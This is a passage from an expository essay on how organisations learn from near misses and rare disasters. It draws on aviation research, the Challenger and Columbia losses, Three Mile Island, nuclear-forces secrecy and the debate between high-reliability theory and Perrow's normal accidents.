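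The evidence that small events can stand in for large ones also has a gap. When Haunschild and Sullivan analyzed accidents and incidents separately, they found that varied accidents reduced later accidents and varied incidents reduced later incidents. They did not report whether learning from incidents prevented accidents. Airline data from 1990 to 2007 suggest that it can do so. Airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning.

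Studies of other industries also found that organisations learn from failure. Madsen (2009) found that in American coal mining, experience of earlier disasters made later ones less likely. Madsen and Desai found that organisations launching rockets learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. Kim and Miner (2007) found that American commercial banks could improve their chances of survival by learning from other banks' failures and near-failures. The bank study is the most relevant to a risk without repeated trials, because the mining and launch organisations were learning from the kind of failure they wanted to prevent.

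It is less clear whether worse failures teach more. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* cites the airline, mining and rocket studies as evidence that they do. But in Haunschild and Sullivan's full sample, airlines whose past events were more severe later had more accidents and incidents. Only the specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft, had fewer after more severe events. Severe events may have motivated some airlines to change, but in others may only have been a sign that the airline was unsafe.

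### Do small and large accidents have the same causes?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, made a much stronger claim for small accidents. From insurance records and factory reports, he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. He argued that all of them came from the same causes, so a company could prevent the major injuries by preventing the minor accidents.

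Heinrich's ratio is not a general law. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, of which 11.8 were fatal, or about eight non-fatal accidents for each fatal one. These categories differ from Heinrich's, and the ratio depends on what people count and how thoroughly they report it. Even a stable ratio would not show that the causes are the same. A city might have 50 bicycle thefts for every murder every year, but better bicycle locks would not reduce the murders.

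The evidence on whether minor and serious events share causes is mixed. Haunschild and Sullivan analysed fatal and non-fatal accidents together, partly because earlier research had found that the same factors seemed to affect both. In their data, airlines with high accident rates also tended to have high incident rates. The correlation was 0.49, so each rate accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation may reflect how well each airline was run, but it still suggests that incidents are a useful, though incomplete, guide to accidents.

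The rates of large and small accidents can also move in opposite directions. Bulk Transporter's *Serious crashes level off, but threats persist* reports 2025 figures from Lytx, a company that sells safety technology for vehicle fleets. Severe crashes per mile fell by 4%, while minor collisions rose by 5% and low-severity incidents by 16%. One year of a vendor's data proves little about causes, but a manager who tracked only the small crashes would have wrongly concluded that severe crashes were rising too.

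Heinrich's claim is plausible where luck determines how bad an accident is. A spanner dropped from a scaffold may hit the ground, a foot or a head, and the same precaution prevents all three. The claim is much less plausible where a disaster needs several safeguards to fail together. In 1995 a Delta Air Lines flight attendant who was standing despite the pilot's warning was seriously injured in severe turbulence. Stricter rules about sitting down could prevent many such injuries without helping anyone find cracks in the fuselage.

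The NRC's method avoids this mistake by measuring how far each event went along a path to core damage. Workers' broken legs score zero, however common they are, but a failed generator may score highly even if nobody was hurt.

### What makes a good proxy?

A small event can teach people about a catastrophe only if the two share causes. The United crew's near miss met this condition almost perfectly, because the TWA crew faced the same danger at the same mountain. For a disaster that has never happened, people have to infer the shared causes from theory, and they may be wrong.

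People must also recognise that the event was a near miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that only 33% of the nursing staff surveyed correctly recognised near misses. Someone then has to tell everyone who could make the same mistake. United's managers understood the danger, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

There must be enough cases too, and this is hardest to achieve when each case is very dangerous. Suppose that a certain kind of event has a probability $q$ of ending in catastrophe each time it occurs. The chance that people get at least $n$ near misses before the first catastrophe is

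$$(1-q)^n .$$

If $q$ is 1%, there is a 90% chance of at least ten warnings. If it is 40%, as the NRC estimated for the Browns Ferry fire, the chance of at least three warnings is only 22%, and the chance of at least ten is less than 1%. So people are likely to have plenty of near misses to study if several safeguards remain between each one and disaster. If only one weak safeguard remains, the first such event may well become the disaster, and people need to learn from events earlier in the sequence that leads to it.

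Good safety work also leaves fewer failures to learn from. In Liu and Triantis's computer simulation, organisations that paid more attention to safety made fewer errors and so learned less from failure. Near misses and reports of minor faults can make up for this if people keep looking for them as accidents become rare.

Finally, people need time to act between the warning and the catastrophe. Six weeks was long enough for United to warn TWA about a mountain. Eighteen months might have been enough to retrain operators at other reactors after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse. If a technology's basic design is faulty, replacing the design may take years, and the old one stays in use until then. People can also spend the time on the wrong repair, as de Havilland did after the Elba crash.

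## Why do close calls often make people less careful?

When a United crew barely missed a mountain in 1974, the airline's managers took it as a warning. They could also have taken comfort from it, since the crew got away unharmed. The risk of disaster on any flight is the chance $a$ that trouble starts, multiplied by the chance $q$ that trouble, once it has started, ends in disaster:

$$\text{risk}=a\times q .$$

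A near miss is a reason to raise the estimate of $a$, how often the fault occurs, and to lower the estimate of $q$, the chance that it is fatal. Suppose engineers expect a certain fault on one flight in 100. They don't know how dangerous it is, so they treat every value of $q$ as equally likely, which averages one half. That puts the risk at 0.5% per flight. Over the next 100 flights, the fault appears ten times and does no harm. Going by this record, they should now expect the fault on one flight in ten, and the chance that the next one is fatal has fallen to $1/12$, or about 8%. The risk per flight has therefore risen to about 0.8%. Someone who noticed only that the ten faults did no harm would think the risk had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

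Real records are seldom this easy to read. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports one month of radar data on aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. There were no actual collisions. The last column follows from the other two:

| Airport | Near-collisions | Encounters between aircraft | Near-collisions per 100,000 encounters |
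|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Atlanta had the most near-collisions and Memphis had by far the highest rate, though five events are too few to conclude much from. Neither column shows whether an airport was lucky or its controllers were good at handling aircraft close together.

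### The lucky manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to judge a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the third, it was facing the wrong way and the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

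In the next experiments, participants ran a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through conditions that could wreck its wheels. The Dillon and Tinsley materials show that, in one of these experiments, everyone saw the same failure data and the only difference was that one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risk.

Participants who knew about the near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. It might have been reasonable for them to treat a rover's survival of several storms as some evidence that storms are survivable, but Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well. They speculate that the feeling of safety comes from quick associations, while the probability estimate comes from following rules.

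Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, found that pilots rated the decisions behind a close call very similarly to those behind a flight that went well. But reading about a close call did not appear to change the pilots' own later decisions, in a study large enough to have detected an effect. So the evidence that people misjudge close calls is stronger than the evidence that they then act less safely.

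### Almost a disaster, or a disaster avoided

People's response to a near miss also depends on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The researchers call this a *resilient* near miss, and they call one that people see as a disaster that almost happened a *vulnerable* near miss. A hurricane that turns away and leaves a street untouched is likely to seem resilient. One that spares a house but drops a tree on the neighbour's empty car is more likely to seem vulnerable.

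In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that signs of harm counteract the reassurance of a near miss. People who think of a past storm as a resilient near miss are less likely to prepare for the next one than people who don't, even when both know the same facts about its cost and probability. Dillon thinks the experience changes how bad people imagine a disaster would be more than how likely they think it is. Personality also matters, and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that predicts how a person will tend to see a near miss.

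The evidence that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them is weaker than AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* suggests when it calls the research "unequivocal." Dillon cites a study of people who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then missed South Carolina. It found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave for Hurricane Fran later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland. Of the 106 who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, between 78% and 91% reported a higher perception of risk, depending on the hazard. The survey can't show that the close calls caused this, but a student whose leg was nearly caught in a machine has probably had a vulnerable near miss.

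The distinction may also explain why airlines improved only after near misses with an obvious danger in the 1990–2007 data from *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016). According to Georgetown University, an airline learns from a near miss only if the event belongs to a recognised category and people know that this category has caused accidents before. No near miss can meet the second condition for a catastrophe that has never happened, so somebody has to persuade people by argument that the event was dangerous.

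### Challenger

People can gradually get used to a danger as near misses pass without harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it *normalisation of deviance* when an organisation comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed them. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

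The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The gas was never supposed to damage the rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened when gas did damage them.

The first time engineers found a partly eroded ring, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. That decision was the turning point, because afterwards they treated erosion as something the joint was known to survive. They used each later case to judge how much erosion was acceptable. When the erosion was worse and the shuttle still returned, they widened the accepted range to include it.

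Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of signals that reached the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none, which gave engineers reason to think the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The third kind were routine, because damage eventually became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

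A launch in January 1985 produced the clearest warning. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, and afterwards engineers found that gas had got past the first ring and reached the second. They realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But the second ring was undamaged, and such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, so the tests remained a low priority. The cold returned a year later, and on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, engineers worried about the temperature had no test results to support them.

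Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, compared these launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas most of NASA's managers believed that the joint was safe. This matters for prevention because the threat of punishment might deter people from taking a risk they recognise, but not one they don't know they are taking. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* puts more blame on particular decisions. It finds that NASA and its contractor failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Some engineers had objected in the months before the launch, so not everyone believed that the joint was safe.

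NASA did stop flights, sometimes for months, to repair faults that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. Accepting an anomaly isn't always a mistake, because any new machine will surprise its designers in harmless ways. But the board found that engineers understood what was happening to the rings and never why. They had accepted the erosion because earlier flights had survived it, without an explanation they could have used to judge when that record would stop being a reliable guide.

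### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle seventeen years later. On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and damaged the left wing.

The shuttle's design allowed for neither eroded rings nor foam strikes. But its heat-resistant tiles were fragile, and NASA budgeted from the start for replacing some after every flight, so foam damage looked like a maintenance cost. Engineers classed it as "in-family", meaning within their experience. NASA had introduced that label after *Challenger* so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but as a result familiar ones got less.

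Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters and damaged it. Managers gave this event a lower status than earlier losses of the same kind, and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight. Nobody had tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing, and there had been fewer than ten known losses from that spot, too few to show that a strike would be safe. By the exact form of the rule of three, even ten harmless strikes would be consistent with a chance as high as 26% that the next one would be fatal.

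The loss of *Columbia* makes it harder to hope that people learn from disasters, because NASA had already responded to the loss of *Challenger*. It had replaced managers, recorded every anomaly, looked for trends and brought engineers and astronauts into the final reviews. Vaughan gives several reasons why this failed. The Rogers Commission had concentrated on individuals and procedures and said little about the budgets and schedules that Congress and the White House imposed. NASA created a new safety office but gave it no direct authority over safety at its centres, where projects funded the safety staff who checked them. Later budget cuts undid some of the other reforms.

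Vaughan also describes what she calls *structural secrecy*. Everyone at the agency knew about the foam and the O-rings, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, so each review passed the same judgement up to people who could not check it independently. More signatures made the judgement look better supported without adding evidence.

*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the accidents, so the board's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. Both histories also start from a disaster and work backwards, so they show how normalisation can lead to catastrophe, but not how often organisations accept an anomaly and turn out to be right.

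### Where the Davis-Besse warning stopped

Some people understood the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio well. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open. As cooling water escaped, a gauge reading led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about twenty minutes they found the open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

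Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. In November 1977 Kelly urged the company to tell its customers' operators not to shut off the emergency cooling too early. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, made the same case more forcefully and warned that at full power the mistake could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The advice went to the department that dealt with customers, where a manager worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem by filling the system completely with water. In August the manager asked another department about this, but nobody had settled the question by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor running near full power at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators, who had never received the warning, trusted the same kind of gauge and cut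 back the cooling, and about half the core melted.

The regulator also had parts of the warning. A staff memo in January 1978 described how the gauge could mislead operators, but it stayed inside the agency. An inspector, James Creswell, kept pressing colleagues about Davis-Besse and finally met with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island set out most of this history in 1979. Unlike the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, Dunn asked what would have happened with worse luck. But he could not send instructions to the plants himself, and the people who had that authority treated the matter as a routine technical query. The lesson was valid, but after thirteen months it still had not left the company.

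### Secrecy and blame in the nuclear forces

An organisation may also have reasons to keep its near misses quiet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records and interviews to study accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. In one case, on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly and signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his car's lights.

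Sagan saw several obstacles to learning from such events. Their meaning is ambiguous, as it was at NASA. People who expect blame have a reason to leave things out of their reports or describe a failure as a success, and commanders have a reason to pass on the flattering version. Secrecy keeps the remaining information from other units with the same weakness and from outsiders who might question the official account.

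People can learn too narrow a lesson even from a serious, widely known accident. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The United States then stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons, which was a real improvement. The bomber had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a broken connection. But the planners had not seen that this safeguard against false alarms could cause one. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed onto the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in a surprise attack.

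Chatham House, a British research institute, similarly complains that nuclear-armed states today often play down accidents or withhold the details, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible and to learn from what happened. It credits the United States with some openness, and notes that the US Air Force introduced new rules, including placards to label stored weapons, after mishandling six nuclear warheads in 2007. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since details of a weakness could help an enemy. But it also means that the public knows only about the near misses that officials allowed to be disclosed, and outsiders can't tell how many others there were.

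### When the parties disagree about the lesson

Even after an event becomes public, those involved may dispute what it means. The ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic on 28 September 1994, killing 852 people. The official investigators concluded that waves had torn off the ship's bow door and let water onto the car deck. The German shipyard that built the ferry blamed poor maintenance. Neither the shipyard nor the operators were neutral, because a weak design would count against the shipyard and poor maintenance would count against the operators.

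Rerup and Zbaracki (2021), in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events*, followed four of the parties that tried to learn from the sinking. They judged the lessons by March and colleagues' two tests, validity (being right about causes) and reliability (being shared and stable). Some lessons passed both tests, but more were only partly valid and partly reliable. Rerup and Zbaracki don't regard this as a failure, because different parties notice different aspects of an event, and in their model conflict between the parties is essential to learning.

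The rules that followed the *Estonia* give this view some support. In 1996, more than a year before the investigators' final report, several northern European states agreed that ferries must stay stable with water on the car deck. They could accept that lesson without settling who was to blame for the door. Agreement without conflict can be worse, as with NASA's stable and widely shared but mistaken belief that foam was harmless. But Rerup and Zbaracki studied an accident that had already happened, with a wreck and a known death toll. When the catastrophe is hypothetical, a party that dislikes the lesson can deny, perhaps correctly, that there was any danger.

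### Remedies that have been tried

Leaders can make people better at noticing near misses. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined NASA's anomaly reports on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 (dates from BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). Staff reported more near misses when NASA emphasized safety more and when a project's stakes were higher. Laboratory experiments confirmed that both factors made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) found that students and NASA managers judged near misses more critically after messages about accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk.

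These results are useful, but they concern recognition and reporting and don't show that fewer missions failed. People may also recognise a near miss without reporting it. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, about half the nurses surveyed said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. Even when someone does file a report, it still has to reach a person with the power to act, as Davis-Besse showed.

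Another approach is to listen to people who have not got used to the problem. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* (Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara, 2024) proposes that hospitals treat complaints from patients and families as safety data. One example is Martha's Rule in Britain, which helps families get an urgent second review. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 in 2021 after her family had repeatedly raised concerns. The proposal is plausible, but the paper is an opinion piece with no new data. The approach would also be harder to apply to technical problems like the O-ring, which few outsiders could have judged, than to illness, where patients can see that someone is getting worse.

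The most direct remedy for an engineer facing a single near miss is to work out what would have happened with slightly worse luck, as Dunn did, or as analysts do when they score precursors. This takes time and money, and no organisation can do it for every anomaly when each flight produces dozens. Someone has to choose which ones to study, and that person can also be reassured by the fact that earlier anomalies ended harmlessly. Leaders' emphasis on safety can also fade. Everyone at NASA knew about *Challenger*, yet according to BYU News, *Columbia* flew at a time when the agency's staff were reporting few near misses.

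## Can an organisation avoid an error it has never made?

NASA lost two shuttles after its engineers had got used to faults that had previously done no harm. Some other organisations do equally dangerous work every day and rarely have a serious accident. In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine pilot, Karlene Roberts a psychologist and Gene Rochlin a physicist.

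They studied what became known as *high-reliability organisations*, which run hazardous technologies with far fewer serious accidents than theory would predict. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organisations seek trials without errors, "lest the next error be the last trial". If these organisations succeed, they have done on a small scale what a society would have to do about a risk that allows no repeated trials.

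### A quarter of a million landings

The group started with American air traffic control, the electricity network of the Californian company PG&E, and two US Navy aircraft carriers. It later added PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, as Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. The researchers chose these organisations because they had good records. They watched people at work on ordinary days, whereas most earlier research had begun with an accident.

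It is hard to be careful on an aircraft carrier, because aircraft land on a short, moving deck among fuel, bombs and running engines, and many of the crew are about 20 years old. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so. In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing. For each landing, sailors had to adjust four engines below deck to the aircraft's weight and speed so that a cable could stop it. Those landings required about a million settings, yet the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors thought there had been six or seven serious errors of this kind in the whole fleet over twenty years.

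### What they learn from when nothing goes wrong

High-reliability organisations begin by naming the events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners. Schulman (2021), a political scientist who worked with the Berkeley group, describes how managers work backwards from these events to the errors that could cause them, and then to the conditions that make those errors likely, such as a missing backup, a noisy control room or two departments that no longer trust each other. Operators treat such conditions as a reason to stop. At a nuclear plant, someone who says "we're operating outside of analysis" can get the reactor shut down.

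Here the feedback comes from comparing the plant with a model of how it could fail. Operators get this feedback immediately, without an accident, but only for failures that somebody has included in the model. Staff at the better organisations know about this limit. Schulman quotes a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant who, after revising a procedure, warned supervisors about their crews: "Don't let them think we've thought of everything".

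These organisations also treat small deviations as failures. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) summarises the psychologist Karl Weick's finding that people in them take a single lapse as a sign that other parts of the system may be weak too, and don't take a run of success as proof of competence. Flight Safety Australia gives an example from aircraft maintenance. Engineers found circuit breakers of the wrong strength in some Saab 340 airliners. They could have just fitted the right ones, but they asked what the worst result might have been, realised that wires could overheat and catch fire, and warned other operators in December 2016. They learned of the danger from a harmless fault, before it caused a fire. But they could recognise the fault only because somebody had already worked out how strong the breaker should be.

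Redundancy, the use of backups and duplicate checks, lets people get feedback from one another. While a carrier's crew prepares to stop an aircraft, up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship listen to the settings over the radio. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced sailors don't follow the chatter closely but react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine. The crew can therefore learn of a wrong setting from a colleague's objection rather than from a crash.

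The value of these checks depends on whether the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three people misses a wrong setting with probability $q$, and there is a probability $c$ that all three are relying on the same false information about the aircraft's weight. The chance that the error gets past everyone is then

$$c+(1-c)\,q^3 .$$

If $q$ is 1% and $c$ is zero, one wrong setting in a million gets through. If $c$ is one in a thousand, about one in a thousand gets through, and a fourth checker with the same information would make almost no difference. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the same is true of machinery, where backups protect against random breakdowns but not against design mistakes, which every copy shares.

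In an emergency, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to suspend flying, without asking anyone, if they see a danger. Officers don't punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who is right. The organisation acts on one person's suspicion without waiting for an event to confirm it. This causes some unnecessary stoppages, which Schulman says these organisations deliberately accept.

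Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor can only decide to stop, and that stopping is nearly always safe at sea when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses. Giving people on the spot more freedom than the choice to stop is riskier. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure and sometimes caused one, and often nobody can tell beforehand which it will be.

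The last practice is constant rehearsal. Before a carrier deploys, its crew spends weeks handling single aircraft and many more weeks handling them in growing numbers. Sailors make their mistakes while the pace is slow enough to correct them. Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to a huge school where all but the most junior people both teach and learn. They also thought constant crew turnover helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and sailors carried stories of past trouble from ship to ship. When the navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks.

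It is less certain that these practices produced the good records. The researchers picked organisations that had succeeded, so they could not say how many others did the same things and had a disaster anyway. La Porte concluded that the practices might be necessary but not sufficient. Some may not even be necessary. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts retells an army story, probably invented, about a gun crew in which one man always stood aside with his fist held out. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man's job had been to hold the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations have similar useless habits, but the researchers knew too little about the organisations' history to identify them.

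### Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a much gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand. It is *tightly coupled* if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene.

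Either property may be manageable on its own. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to sort out a muddle. A simple process may fail fast, but in a way that its designers foresaw and could guard against. In a system with both properties, several small failures can combine unexpectedly and do damage before operators work out what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow therefore called serious accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they follow from the design, even if they are rare and the staff are careful.

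This directly challenges the Berkeley practices. If nobody has thought of a combination of failures, managers can't list it as a danger and crews can't rehearse for it. People also won't recognise a small deviation as the start of a disaster if they don't know that the two are connected.

In *The Limits of Safety*, his study of American nuclear forces, Scott Sagan presented the two views as rivals, one pessimistic and one optimistic. La Porte denied that they competed, and they do not strictly contradict each other. Suppose a type of plant has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year. Researchers who watched one plant for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, and might call it highly reliable. But a hundred such plants would have a disaster about once a decade on average. Perrow would then be right that disasters happen, even though the plants' managers were doing excellent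 work. The chance of an unrecoverable failure depends on how low the risk is each time and how many times people take it, and neither theory provides these numbers.

### Were the systems as hard to run as they looked?

Leveson and colleagues, who come mainly from engineering, think both sides misdescribed the systems they argued about. Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, and the ratings don't match the accident records. Nuclear weapons and aircraft were in the most dangerous category, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing was in the safest category, but it includes refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that the ratings might be partly circular, since a low accident rate could have led him to rate a system as simple and loosely coupled.

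Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but they object to treating them as fixed features of an industry. Engineers can often choose a simpler or looser design, though it is usually somewhat less efficient.

Their main example is air traffic control, which counts against the Berkeley group as well. Its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few links between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it mattered. The Berkeley group had presented it as a complex, tightly coupled system that people ran safely through skill and culture. If loose coupling is why flying is so safe, the record shows that designers can sometimes remove the dangers Perrow described, not that good habits can overcome them.

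A recent disaster shows how much depends on that separation. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided close to Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had failed to review its routes and data regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. According to FedScoop (2026), the investigators found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk". Its decades of safe flying still count, but it was one of the original three organisations, and it did not use the warnings it had about exactly the kind of event it was supposed to prevent.

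Leveson and colleagues also doubt that other organisations could copy the Berkeley practices. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations have nearly full technical knowledge of what they do, and that their methods change slowly. It was also unusually easy to put safety first on the carriers, because the researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war, the captain may have to launch aircraft anyway.

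American naval flying in 2025 fits this argument only loosely. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025) reports eleven flight accidents of the most serious class by its publication. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* quotes an expert who blames long deployments and worn equipment. But these totals cover all naval flying, and at least one of the crashes happened off San Diego, far from any fighting.

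SUBSAFE, the submarine programme that the US Navy set up after losing the *Thresher*, was the only organisation Leveson and colleagues found that put safety above everything else. It covers only flooding and recovery from flooding, where safety hardly ever conflicts with the mission because a flooded submarine cannot carry out any mission.

Their last objection is that reliability and safety are different. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs as it descended towards Mars, which produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines, and the craft crashed. Every part had met its specification, and the fault lay in how the parts worked together. There was no small deviation for anyone to notice, and a backup computer running the same software would have failed in the same way.

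### The deaths behind the rules

By the time the Berkeley researchers went aboard, the US Navy had been flying from carriers for more than sixty years. In 1945 alone, naval aviation had 13,201 serious accidents outside combat, which killed 3,171 pilots and aircrew. Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* gives these rates:

| Period | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
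|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 |
| 1953 | 51.2 |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 |

These figures also include flying from land, but they show how dangerous the work was before it became reliable. Some of the steepest improvement came early. According to *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011), the navy more than halved its rate of major accidents between 1958 and 1963, while flying some of the most difficult new aircraft in its history. The Naval Safety Center gives much of the credit for the long decline to equipment and standard procedures. Two major changes were the angled deck, which lets an aircraft that misses the cables take off again without hitting aircraft parked ahead, and a system of lenses that shows pilots whether they are approaching at the right height.

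Rochlin and colleagues called the navy's flight manuals "the book of historical errors", because the manuals forbid actions that have turned out badly before. When a sailor on the *Enterprise* avoided a mistake that nobody on the ship had ever made, it was usually because someone on another ship had made it. The navy had been through the cycle of failure, diagnosis, changed practice and spread many times before the researchers arrived. Roberts acknowledges that all the organisations took many years to reach the level the group observed.

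The Berkeley researchers did not expect a newcomer to skip this stage. In 1987, when the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that the crew would need several training periods of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that some would die while learning unless they were "remarkably lucky". This forecast rested partly on the view that the Soviet navy was rigid and trained its sailors less on the job. But the people who knew these practices best thought that even a navy that could watch the Americans would probably lose lives while learning.

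Nuclear power is a better example of avoiding errors in advance. Engineers at American plants study accidents that have never occurred, including ones more severe than the plants were designed to withstand. Because they understand the physics of a reactor, they can work out from theory some of what they would otherwise have to learn from failures. But that theory came from experiments and years of operation, and engineers corrected it after accidents.

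### When nobody can say what an error is

Schulman is more sympathetic to the Berkeley research than Leveson and colleagues are, but he places an even stricter limit on it. To avoid errors, people must be able to recognise them. Every air traffic controller knows that two aircraft a mile apart at the same height are too close. Schulman calls such an error "decidable". High-reliability organisations can decide what counts as an error because they run mature technologies and do the same things repeatedly. He writes that they are not research organisations developing untried systems, and warns against applying his account to anyone else.

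Even in established organisations, deciding whether an error was a near miss or an accident can take some judgement. Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, interviewed members of a large defence organisation and found that they balanced looking ahead against looking back when making this decision.

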